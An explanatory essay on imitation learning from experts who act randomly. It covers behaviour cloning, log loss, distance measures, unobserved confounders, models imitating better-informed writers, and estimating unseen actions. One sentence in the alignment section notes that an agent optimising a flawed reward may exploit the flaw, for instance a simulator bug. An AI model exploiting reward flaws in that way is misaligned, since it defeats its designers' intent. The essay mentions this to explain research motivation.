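# Learning from Experts Who Vary: What Stochastic Demonstrations Can and Cannot Teach

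## Demonstrations from an expert who does not always act the same way

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a learner works out how to act from records of an expert at work. The records show each situation the expert faced and what the expert did, but they don't include a score for the result. Engineers have used the method for self-driving cars, helicopter flight, robots and video games. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) also applies it to text generation, since a language model that learns to predict the next word of human writing is learning to imitate the people who wrote it.

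The usual reason for learning from demonstrations is that showing a task is easier than specifying it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane and much else. They could drive competently, but they did not believe they could write down the weights that define "driving well".

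Much of the theory of imitation concerns an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, but people often vary. A driver who meets the same obstacle on the same road may pass it on the left one day and on the right the next. Each record shows one thing the driver did and gives no direct evidence of what else the driver might have done. This makes learning harder and the task ambiguous, because "learn from this driver" can mean several things.

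### The formal setting

Theorists model the expert's task as a Markov decision process. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses a version in which a run lasts a fixed number of steps $H$, called the horizon. At each step the expert is in some state $s$, which describes the current situation, and takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state, with transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1.

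A policy π is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action (the rule may differ from step to step). Its value is the total reward it earns in an average run:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The learner holds N demonstrations, also called trajectories. Each records one run of the expert's policy π\* as a sequence of states and the actions taken in them. A person might produce them by steering a machine with a keyboard or joystick, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes. The records don't include rewards, and the learner does not know the transition probabilities. In offline imitation, the learner has only this fixed dataset. In online imitation, it can also act in the environment and ask the expert what it would do in the states the learner reaches. Foster and colleagues stress that π\*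 is an arbitrary policy and need not be optimal.

### A driver and an obstacle

A deterministic expert always takes the same action in the same state, while a stochastic expert draws its action from a probability distribution for that state. The support of that distribution is the set of actions with a probability above zero.

Suppose a driver who comes upon an obstacle in the lane passes on the left with probability 0.60, passes on the right with probability 0.39, and stops with probability 0.01. This driver is a stochastic expert whose support is {left, right, stop}.

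Sometimes only the set matters. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, define a non-deterministic policy as a function from each state to a non-empty set of actions, any of which the agent may choose. They had medical software in mind. Several treatments may be roughly equal in effect, and a system that lists them all leaves the physician room to weigh a patient's history or dislike of a side effect. A non-deterministic description of the driver is just the list of three actions, with no frequencies attached. (Usage is not uniform. Rajaraman and colleagues' summary of results has "Non. Det." for what is here a stochastic expert.)

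Language models often learn from experts who vary. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, treat the prompt as the state and the response as the action. Economists call it "mixing" when a decision maker acts differently in the same state, which here means that the same prompt gets different responses.

Variation in an expert's actions can make the expert harder to imitate even when it doesn't make the expert perform worse. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with three experts who had to travel right and down to reach a goal. All three were optimal, and they differed only in how randomly they chose between the two moves. When there were few demonstrations, imitators that learned to predict the expert's action from the state earned less reward the more random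 their expert was.

### Behaviour cloning and log loss

That method of prediction is behaviour cloning. It treats the demonstrations as an ordinary supervised learning problem, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct answer. In its simplest form the learner picks, from the set Π of policies its model can represent, the one that disagrees with the expert least often:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \frac{1}{NH}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\{\pi_t(s_t^i) \neq a_t^i\}$$

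Each term in the sum is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. Theorems about the method usually assume realizability, meaning that Π contains the expert's policy.

Counting mismatches works for a deterministic expert but not for the driver. Suppose the records show the driver meeting the obstacle 100 times, passing on the left 60 times, passing on the right 39 times and stopping once. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the records 40% of the time. A policy that goes left, right and stops in the same proportions as the driver disagrees about 49% of the time, because its random choices often differ from the driver's. The policy that resembles the driver less therefore has fewer mismatches.

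Log loss repairs this. It asks how much probability the policy gave to the action that the expert in fact took:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \frac{1}{\pi_t(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}$$

Minimising this sum is the same as maximising the probability of the recorded actions, which is why statisticians call it maximum likelihood. Always going left now has infinite loss, because it gives probability zero to 40 of the recorded actions. Choosing each action a third of the time has a loss of 1.10 per meeting (in natural logarithms), and matching the driver's recorded proportions has a loss of 0.72, the lowest possible on these records. Rajaraman and colleagues note that if the learner is free to choose any distribution in each state, minimising log loss means playing the frequencies in the data. These frequencies may differ from the driver's true probabilities.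 About 37% of the time, 100 meetings will include no stop. Minimising log loss then gives stopping a probability of zero, and no method can learn from the records an action that they don't contain.

### How far apart two policies are

A learner's policy will almost never match the expert's exactly, so the theory needs a measure of the gap. Write $p$ and $q$ for the action probabilities of two policies in one state. Total variation distance adds up the differences and halves the sum:

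$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

Total variation distance (TV) runs from 0 to 1. If a coin flip decides whether the driver or an imitator handles the obstacle, an observer who sees only the action can identify which one acted with probability at most 1/2 + TV/2. *A Tight Superlinear Lower Bound on the Sketching Dimension* (2026) sets out this standard bound.

Hellinger distance compares square roots instead. *Sample-Optimal and Efficient Learning of Tree Ising models* (2020) gives its square as

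$$d^2_{\mathrm{Hel}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(\sqrt{p(a)} - \sqrt{q(a)}\right)^2$$

which also lies between 0 and 1. (Foster and colleagues leave out the factor of one half, so their squared distances are twice as large.) Square roots magnify differences between small probabilities, and this matters for rare actions. Compare two imitators of the driver. A near-copy goes left with probability 0.59, right with 0.40 and stops with 0.01. A never-stopper uses 0.61, 0.39 and 0. Both are at total variation distance 0.01 from the driver. The squared Hellinger distance is about 0.00005 for the near-copy and 0.005 for the never-stopper, some 95 times larger.

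The difference shows up over repeated meetings. For n independent observations, the squared Hellinger distance becomes $1-(1-d^2_{\mathrm{Hel}})^n$. *Distribution free M-estimation* (2025) gives this formula, along with inequalities that convert it back to total variation. After 100 meetings, an observer trying to tell the near-copy from the driver is right at most 55% of the time. An observer trying to tell the never-stopper from the driver can be right about 82% of the time by answering "driver" if there was a stop in those meetings and "imitator" if there was none.

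Policies that act over many states can be compared state by state or by whole trajectories. Rajaraman and colleagues average the total variation distance over the states the expert visits, while Foster and colleagues apply the Hellinger distance to the probabilities of whole trajectories.

### Five things to want from the driver's records

Someone who holds this driver's records might want any of the following:

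1. The exact frequencies: 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01.
2. The support: left, right and stop are all things this driver does, and nothing else is.
3. A policy whose value is at least as high as the driver's.
4. The behaviour the driver intended, with slips taken out.
5. The driver's goals.

A learner that knew the expert's exact frequencies could also match its support and value, since two policies with the same probabilities earn the same expected reward under any reward function. But a finite dataset gives only estimates, and an estimate can be close on one target and far off on another. The table scores four policies on a single encounter with the obstacle, under two guesses at the hidden reward. Under the first, passing on either side earns 1 and stopping earns 0. Under the second, passing on the right earns 1, passing on the left earns 0.5, and stopping earns 0.

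| Policy (left, right, stop) | TV from the driver | Driver's support? | Value if both sides pay 1 | Value if left pays only 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The driver (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) | 0 | yes | 0.990 | 0.690 |
| Always left (1, 0, 0) | 0.40 | no | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Equal thirds | 0.32 | yes | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Never-stopper (0.61, 0.39, 0) | 0.01 | no | 1.000 | 0.695 |

Always going left gets both the frequencies and the support wrong. It beats the driver under the first reward but does much worse than the driver under the second, and the learner cannot see which reward applies. Choosing each of the three actions equally often gets the support right but does worse than the driver under either reward. The policy that never stops gets the support wrong but the frequencies nearly right. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, its expected reward in one meeting can fall below the driver's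 by at most the total variation distance between their action distributions, which is small here.

The driver's one stop in a hundred may be a slip, such as pressing the wrong pedal. In that case, the driver intends to pass on the left about 61% of the time and on the right about 39%. Or the driver may sometimes stop on purpose because the way past looks doubtful. The frequencies of passing left, passing right and stopping are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 in both cases, so a learner could know them perfectly and still not know whether to imitate the stop.

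Imitating an expert more closely can make a learner worse at what the expert is trying to do. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, describes a person who stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time; otherwise the pile collapses. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail just as the person does. If the robot always stacks slowly, it does something the person never does, so its total variation distance from the person is 1. If it always knocks the pile over, the distance is 0.95, so it counts as the closer imitation even though it never succeeds. Christiano makes the same point for several other natural measures.

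The expert's goals are even harder to infer from demonstrations. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that behaviour alone does not determine the reward behind it, because a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. Knowing the goals would not tell us how often the expert chooses each action, either. A driver who only wants to get past, on either side, could just as well go left 10% of the time.

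A learner can also match the expert's value without finding the goals, and Abbeel and Ng built a method on this. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just collided or is in the middle lane, with unknown weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of its average feature totals over a run, with later steps counting for less. If the learner's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, the two policies' values differ by at most ε for any permitted weights, so the learner doesn't need to find the real ones.

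### Why imitation appealed to people working on alignment

Alignment research aims to build AI systems that act as their users intend. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, but Leike and colleagues observe that users have only an implicit understanding of what they want. An agent that optimises a flawed reward may exploit the flaw, for instance a bug in its simulator. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Learning from imitation* cites these problems as a reason to prefer demonstrations, which don't require anyone to write the reward by hand. Leike and colleagues write, "An agent imitating aligned human behavior sufficiently well should be aligned as well," but they also list drawbacks, including that a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source.

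Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a more direct safety argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be an extremely poor imitation of a human. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) offers less reassurance, because a system that imitates humans is imitating agents who have goals of their own and are not always benign.

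The Arbital essay describes the basic appeal of imitation: a copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do". This is a claim about support, and Christiano himself concluded that it is not guaranteed for real systems, which cannot copy a person exactly. In the driver example, a small imitation error is enough to break it. An imitator that goes left with probability 0.60, right with 0.38, stops with 0.01 and accelerates into the obstacle with 0.01 is also at total variation distance 0.01 from the driver.

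## Finding out why the expert's actions vary

Suppose a car's dashboard camera films the same junction on many runs. The picture is the same every time, but the car brakes in half the runs and drives on in the other half. Whether a learner should copy those frequencies depends on why the actions vary, and at least five explanations fit this record.

The driver may be indifferent between the actions. On an empty road with no hurry, braking and driving on could be equally good, and a learner that always does one of them loses nothing. How often the driver does each then reflects habit, so the learner should aim to match the value the driver achieves, or to learn the support (the set of actions the driver sometimes takes) if somebody else will choose among them.

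Sometimes the expert mixes actions deliberately. A rock-paper-scissors player who plays each move a third of the time, with no pattern from round to round, gives an opponent nothing to exploit. A copy that always plays rock loses every round once the opponent notices, so a learner should copy both the player's frequencies and the lack of pattern. Deliberate mixing is a less likely explanation for the junction, because some deterministic policy is always optimal when nobody adapts to the driver and the transition probabilities are fixed.

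Drivers also make mistakes. One wrong action in two would be a strange rate of error, but one accidental stop in a hundred, as at the obstacle, would not. Here the target is the behaviour the driver intended, and recovering it takes an assumption about how slips happen. (The line between error and indifference isn't sharp, since people who choose noisily but sensibly err most where errors cost least.)

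The record may instead pool two drivers, one who always brakes and one who never does, so that neither follows the 50/50 policy. If each run passes two such junctions, one driver brakes at both and the other at neither, but a cloner that samples independently at each junction brakes at only one of them in half its runs, which neither driver ever did. Whoever trains the learner has to decide which driver it should copy, and that choice matters more if one of them drives better.

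The remaining explanation is that the driver can see something the camera doesn't capture. It deserves the most attention because a learner can then match the frequencies of the driver's actions perfectly and still drive badly.

### A red light above the frame

Suppose a traffic light hangs just above the camera's field of view. It is red half the time, and the driver brakes exactly when it is red. Someone who could see the light would call this driver deterministic.

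A cloner that brakes at random half the time matches the recorded frequencies, so its total variation distance from the driver, measured on the camera's pictures, is 0. But it runs half of the red lights and stops at half of the green ones. If the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, the driver averages 1, while the cloner and every other policy that can't see the light average 0.5.

Real mistakes are rarely equally bad. Suppose a needless stop at a green light earns 0.9 and running a red light earns 0. The cloner now averages 0.725, while a policy that always brakes averages 0.95, even though it matches the record much less closely. Matching the expert's frequencies guarantees the expert's value only if the state includes whatever affects both the action and the outcome, and here the camera's picture leaves out the light.

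Statisticians call a hidden variable of this kind an unobserved confounder. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example from real highway data. Drones filming the traffic record each car's speed and position but not the tail light of the car in front, which human drivers use to decide whether to slow down. In the paper's simplified version, the expert's reward is 1 and a perfect clone's is 0.5.

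Hidden information does no harm if it has no bearing on the outcome. A driver might brake whenever a favourite song comes on. If the song doesn't change what braking achieves, a cloner that brakes equally often at random does just as well on average. Zhang and colleagues turn this into an exact test:

1. Draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects, then delete the arrows that leave the action.
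2. Look for a set of variables Z, all visible to the learner, that blocks every remaining path between the action and the reward.
3. If such a set exists, copying the expert's action frequencies given Z also reproduces the expert's rewards. If none exists, no policy worked out from the record will do so in every environment that fits the diagram.

At the junction, a path runs from braking back to the light and on to the reward, and nothing in the picture blocks it. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) studies the harder case of many decisions in a row. Its example is a driver who hears car horns that the video data leave out.

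### Why no method can guarantee the expert's performance

That test needs a causal diagram, which a practitioner may not have. *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines what guarantees are possible for a learner when hidden variables might affect the action, the reward and the next state at every step.

Their argument starts from what a record shows about an action $x$ in a state $s$. Let $P(x \mid s)$ be how often the expert takes it, and $\tilde R(s,x)$ the average reward on those occasions. On the other occasions the expert did something else, so the reward that $x$ would have earned could be anything from 0 to 1. The average reward $R(s,x)$ for a learner that always takes $x$ in that state therefore satisfies

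$$\tilde R(s,x)\,P(x \mid s) \;\le\; R(s,x) \;\le\; \tilde R(s,x)\,P(x \mid s) + 1 - P(x \mid s)$$

At the junction, braking earned 1 whenever the driver did it, which was half the time. Always braking could therefore earn anything from 0.5 to 1, and so could always driving on. If both earn 1, the driver was indifferent and any copy will do. If both earn 0.5, there is a hidden light. The same film is consistent with either. (A real learner is worse off still, since it doesn't see the rewards.)

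The theorem extends this to runs of many steps. Ruan and colleagues prove that for any record in which every combination of state, action and reward has positive probability, some environment would produce exactly that record but leave every possible imitator worse off than the expert, from every state. So no method can guarantee expert performance from such demonstrations in general. This is a worst case, and copying may work well at a particular junction, but the record alone can't establish that it will. More can be learned from the record if the hidden variables affect only the rewards, or only the next states, and Ruan and colleagues give algorithms for these cases that minimise the worst-case shortfall.

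The interval has width $1 - P(x \mid s)$, so it shrinks to a single point when the expert always takes action $x$ in state $s$. This is one reason a deterministic expert is easier to learn from. For the driver at the obstacle, the width is 0.40 for passing on the left and 0.99 for stopping. The record shows almost nothing about what stopping would achieve on occasions when this driver would not have stopped.

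### What the expert sees and what nobody sees

Some hidden variables are hidden from the expert too. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use airline tickets as their example. Pricing experts set a profit margin using their knowledge of seasons and events, which the dataset lacks. Fluctuating operating costs then shift the final price, and the experts don't know those costs when they set the margin. The recorded action is

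$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^\varepsilon_t$$

where $u^o_t$ is what only the expert sees and $u^\varepsilon_t$ is noise that nobody sees.

The learner should try to infer the seasons and events, because responding to them is part of the experts' skill, and it should remove the cost noise, because the experts never chose it. Ordinary cloning doesn't distinguish the two. If costs stay high for several months, earlier prices help to predict the current one partly because they share the same noise, so the cloner learns to reproduce the noise along with the skill.

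Shao and colleagues try to learn the expert's average intended action given the history so far. They assume that the noise simply adds to the action, and that noise $k$ steps ago is independent of noise now. Older history then carries no information about the current noise, so the learner can look for a policy whose errors average zero given that older history. The method needs a value for $k$, and it weakens as $k$ grows because distant history is less informative about the present. It also suits numerical actions, such as setting a price, better than choices such as whether to brake or drive on, where adding noise has no obvious meaning. Even when the method works, it recovers the best policy available without the expert's information, so the expert may still do better.

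### Imitating writers who know more than the model

A language model trained on human text is in much the same position as the camera. The text records what people wrote and leaves out most of what they knew. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, an Alignment Forum essay from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3, sets out what should follow. Let $h$ be the information the writer had and the model lacks. The model's prediction for the text $x$ is an average over the possibilities:

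$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this average is equivalent to guessing a value of $h$ and then writing as though one had observed it.

Suppose everyone who writes about a minor composer knows the composer's year of birth and states it, but a model has only narrowed it down to ten equally likely years. To minimise log loss, the model should give each year a probability of 0.1 and "I'm not sure" a probability near zero, since the writers never said that. It will then name a year in the writers' confident tone and be wrong nine times in ten. The model's probabilities may be perfectly accurate, but a reader who sees only the sentence can't tell that the model was uncertain.

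The essay's main concern is that developers who try to supply everything the writers knew may forget something, and the model will then fill the gap with a guess without any sign that it is guessing. Conversely, a model that knows more than its demonstrators may copy them in gathering information that they needed but it doesn't.

A model's guess can also mislead it later in the same text. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and an expert who knows which is which. A model imitating this expert lacks this information, so it has to pick a box at random. But in its training data, whoever opened a box found the prize, so once the model has picked a box, it predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. The correct probability is 50%, because the model's choice isn't evidence of where the prize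 is. More data doesn't remove this bias. The effect is small when the rest of the text reveals most of what the expert knew.

Several recent experiments bear on the argument. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, test it fairly directly. They broke the answers in a fine-tuning dataset into single claims and questioned the base model to find out which of the claims it already knew. They then trained versions of the model on answers whose factual claims were all known, half known or all unknown, keeping the prompts and the number of refusals fixed. Asked for 500 biographies, the models did as follows:

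| Known claims in training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The model trained only on known claims made about 2,500 unsupported claims, compared with about 6,500 for the model trained on half known and half unknown claims, but it also made fewer true ones. Training on all unknown claims instead of half made little difference to accuracy. The test covers one base model and one dataset, and the number of claims per training answer varied slightly.

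There is a rival explanation. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found that training on unknown facts lowered accuracy on facts the model already knew by about 15 percentage points. If the cause were a learned habit of answering regardless, any new facts should do the same damage. But a million new facts about random identifiers did almost none, while facts about things with realistic names did a lot. They conclude that new facts interfere with similar old ones. Their measure counts only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning, though, and the imitation argument is mainly about things it never knew. Interference may account for some of Becker and colleagues' errors, but the jump in refusals fits the imitation account better. (Neither is the whole story: *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that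 pretraining would produce some errors even on text that contains none.)

The mechanism is easiest to see when a model imitates a copy of itself that has extra information. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a teacher and a student on partial solutions that had gone wrong. The teacher, which could see the reference solution, recovered the right answer in 77% of cases, while the student, which could not, did so in 37%. The paper proves that under its training objective, the best the student can do is match the teacher averaged over the hidden information.

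That average can be worthless, as an example in *PAST* (2026) shows. The task is to write a string of T bits that are all the same. The teacher sees one hidden random bit and repeats it, so it always succeeds. To a student that can't see the hidden bit, each of the teacher's answers looks like a coin flip. A student that already picks each bit at random therefore learns nothing, and with ten bits it succeeds about 0.2% of the time. Other kinds of extra information do transfer, and *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this literature, reports that the effect depends on the kind and amount of information and on the model.

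### Checks on a set of demonstrations

Four checks can narrow down why actions vary: separating the records by demonstrator, adding history, adding sensors, and asking the same expert twice. The table shows the result to expect at the junction if only one explanation applies, but real records often reflect several.

| Why the actions vary | Does each driver vary? | Does history help predict the action? | Does recording the light help? | Same driver, same full scene, twice |
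| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifference | usually | perhaps, through habit | no | may differ |
| Deliberate mixing | yes | no | no | may differ |
| Error | yes | usually not | no | may differ |
| Two drivers pooled | no | yes | no | same |
| Hidden light | yes | no, if the light changes independently | yes | same |

Indifference, mixing and error look much alike here. To tell them apart, someone has to ask the driver whether the other action would have been just as good, or measure how each run turned out.

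**Demonstrator identity.** If each driver is consistent but the drivers differ from one another, the variation comes from pooling their demonstrations. Their differences may not be just a matter of taste. One may drive only at night, for example, and respond to something the camera misses. If every driver brakes half the time, pooling is not the main cause, but a light the camera doesn't show could be.

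If earlier steps help to predict the expert's next action, the actions are not independent draws. Something that persists between steps is affecting them, which could be a habit, the driver's identity or a hidden fact about the run. If earlier steps don't help, the expert may still be using hidden information. For example, a driver may be responding to a light that the learner can't see and that changes independently at each step.

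When the hidden fact stays fixed for a whole run, a learner may be able to work it out from history, but a policy that uses history may also repeat its own early mistakes. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested this with an expert who knew which of five levers was correct for the whole run. In some settings, learners trained offline picked a lever at random and then kept pulling it, because they treated their own first choice as if the expert had made it. They were right one time in five even after 2,000 steps of feedback. Learners trained through interaction matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

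An imitator can predict well on held-out records and still have this problem. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) cites a driving simulation in which imitators that saw the car's past positions predicted expert actions better than imitators that didn't. But the imitators that saw past positions covered about half the distance when driving and had nearly twice as many collisions.

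Adding a second camera that films the light would cut the best achievable log loss at the junction from 0.69 per meeting to 0, which would show that the light explains why the expert's actions vary there. If a new sensor doesn't lower the loss, that rules out only what the sensor measures as the explanation.

A sensor can also improve prediction for the wrong reason. De Haan and colleagues describe a cloner that sees the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The cloner learns to brake when the indicator is on, which is useless when it has to decide when to brake. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, built simulated tasks with similarly misleading inputs, including a maze where wind disturbs the robot's compass. Imitators that used every input almost never succeeded. The paper's two new methods, which used a causal diagram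 to leave out misleading inputs, reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average. When the expert is available, de Haan and colleagues suggest intervening by switching the indicator on or off to see whether the expert's action changes.

**Asking the expert twice** helps only if they face the same full situation both times, including whatever the record leaves out. In a simulator that replays the light as well as the road, the red-light driver gives the same answer both times. Someone who flips a fair coin would give matching answers in ten such pairs only about once in a thousand tries. If the replay matches only the camera's picture, the light can differ, and the red-light driver's two answers disagree half the time, just like the coin-flipper's. Even with a full replay, agreement doesn't prove that the expert used hidden information, because an indifferent driver may answer from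 habit or remember the first answer.

We can learn more by showing the driver only the camera's picture and asking what to do. If the driver asks what colour the light is, the light's colour is the missing variable.

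## Estimating what the demonstrations have not shown

Suppose those checks confirm that the driver at the obstacle is one person choosing at random, and that the camera captures everything the driver responds to. The record is still finite, and this driver stops only once in a hundred encounters. Anyone imitating the driver has to ask whether the record contains every action the driver sometimes takes, and how likely the driver is to take an action it lacks.

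### Two drivers who can leave the same record

Imagine a second driver who never stops, and who passes on the left and right in the same ratio as the first (0.606 to 0.394). No learner can reliably tell the two apart from a limited number of encounters:

1. The driver who sometimes stops does so with probability p, here 0.01. If encounters are independent, the chance of n encounters without a stop is $(1-p)^n$.
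2. When no stop occurs, the two drivers produce any given sequence of lefts and rights with the same relative frequency. Apart from the absence of a stop, nothing in the record bears on which driver made it.
3. A learner has only the record to go on, so it must treat both drivers' stop-free records alike.
4. Whatever it concludes from such a record is wrong about one of the drivers.

In 100 encounters, the first driver makes no stop about 37% of the time, so a learner that takes the absence of a stop to mean "never stops" is wrong about that driver about 37% of the time. A learner that always answers "may stop" is always wrong about the second driver. Guessing at random still leaves errors. The best compromise is to answer "may stop" on 27% of stop-free records, which makes the learner wrong about each driver 27% of the time.

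The learner needs 299 encounters with this obstacle to have a 95% chance of seeing the driver stop at least once. If only one run in twenty passes the obstacle, that takes about 6,000 runs.

More data reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the same argument works for a smaller p. After a million encounters, an action with a probability of one in a million still has a 37% chance of being absent from the record. Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, uses a version of this argument with many possible experts. One always takes the same action. Each of the others adds a different rare action, with a probability chosen to fit the sample size, so that the record has a fair chance of showing only the common action. To leave room for a rare action, a learner must then spread a little probability over all the candidates, because nothing in such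 a record indicates which is the right one. If there are a hundred candidates, each gets about a hundredth of that probability.

### Why a deterministic expert is easier

If the learner knows that the driver always does the same thing at the obstacle, one encounter is enough. The only remaining gaps are states that no run has visited. Rajaraman and colleagues measure these with the missing mass, which here is the probability that the expert is in a state the demonstrations don't contain. They prove that at each time step its expected value is at most

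$$\frac{4}{9}\cdot\frac{|S|}{N}$$

where |S| is the number of states and N the number of demonstrations. With 50 states and 1,000 demonstrations, this is about 2%.

All this depends on knowing that the driver is deterministic, and we can't establish that from the record. A driver who always goes left would produce a hundred passes on the left, but a driver who goes right 1% of the time would produce the same record 37% of the time.

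### Putting a limit on one action

A record with no stops can still show that stopping is uncommon. To find out how uncommon, look for the p at which n encounters without a stop would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three and use it to estimate how common a side effect could be when no patient in a drug trial has had it. After 100 encounters without a stop, it gives an upper limit of about 3% on the driver's stopping rate, at 95% confidence. This means that a driver who stopped more often than that would have produced a stop-free record less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3%.

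The rule covers one action, chosen before anyone looks at the record. It can fail badly when applied to all unseen actions combined. Suppose someone opens each letter with one of 1,000 equally likely greetings. After 100 letters, the rule correctly puts the probability of any particular missing greeting below 3%, but the missing greetings together have a probability of about 90%.

The upper limit is also valid only if the encounters are independent. Suppose the driver stops at every encounter on one day in a hundred and never on other days, and the 100 encounters come from five days. The chance of seeing no stop is then 95%, rather than the 37% it would be if the encounters were independent. The learner has only five independent observations, and with n = 5 the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 45%.

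### Adding up everything unseen

Missing mass can also describe the actions in a single state: it is the total probability of the actions that the record lacks. An action with probability $\pi(a)$ is missing after n visits with probability $(1-\pi(a))^n$, so the expected missing mass is

$$\mathbb{E}[M_n] = \sum_a \pi(a)\,(1-\pi(a))^n \;\le\; \frac{|A|}{e\,n}$$

where |A| is the number of actions and e is about 2.718. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, prove the inequality by looking at one term at a time. A common action contributes little because it has almost certainly appeared already, and an extremely rare one contributes little because it has so little probability to lose. The largest contribution comes from an action with probability 1/(n + 1), and it is never more than 1/(en).

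For three actions and 100 visits, the bound is 1.1%. The driver's true expected missing mass is 0.37%, nearly all of it from stopping. The driver stops with probability 0.01, which is almost exactly the probability that contributes the most expected missing mass after 100 visits. Berend and Kontorovich also show that the bound can't be improved by much. An expert who usually takes one action and takes each of the others with probability close to 1/(n + 1) nearly reaches it.

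The bound falls below 1% after about 37 visits per possible action. For an expert with 1,000 possible actions, that is about 37,000 visits to a single state. No such guarantee exists if the number of possible actions is infinite, as when an expert can write a sentence of any length. Berend and Kontorovich prove that for any rate of decrease, however slow, there is a distribution whose missing mass shrinks more slowly.

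### Estimating the missing mass from the counts

The bound uses only the number of possible actions. The Good-Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War, uses the record itself:

$$\hat M_n = \frac{\text{number of actions seen exactly once}}{n}$$

Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, explain why this works. Suppose each encounter in turn is removed from the record and compared with the rest. Its action would have been new if it appears nowhere else, which is true only of actions that occur exactly once. The share of encounters with such actions therefore estimates the probability that the next encounter will show a new action.

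The table applies the estimate to three records of 100 encounters. Two come from the driver with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The third comes from someone driving on a farm track, whose probabilities we don't know.

| Action | Driver, one stop | Driver, no stop | Farm track |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass left | 60 | 61 | 55 |
| Pass right | 39 | 39 | 36 |
| Stop | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Sound the horn and wait | 0 | 0 | 2 |
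| Reverse | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Turn round | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Drive over the verge | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Actions seen once** | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Good-Turing estimate** | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| **True missing mass** | 0% | 1% | unknown |

The estimate is sensible for the farm track, where three odd manoeuvres have each happened once, which suggests there are others. It is wrong both times for the driver at the obstacle, giving 1% missing when the record is complete and nothing missing when the stop is absent.

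This result is common. The driver stops exactly once in 37% of such records and never in another 37%, so the estimate and the truth have almost the same average but are never both 1% in the same record. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) point out in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that the expected value of the estimate after n observations exactly equals the expected missing mass after n − 1. This equality applies to averages over many records, but the learner has only one record.

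The estimation errors for the driver are only one percentage point in absolute terms, but they can be larger for other experts. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error after n observations between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. In that worst case, the typical error is about 8 percentage points after 100 observations and 0.8 after 10,000. The 3% figure for the farm track is therefore rough. Chatterjee and colleagues show that the error shrinks faster when there are few possible actions.

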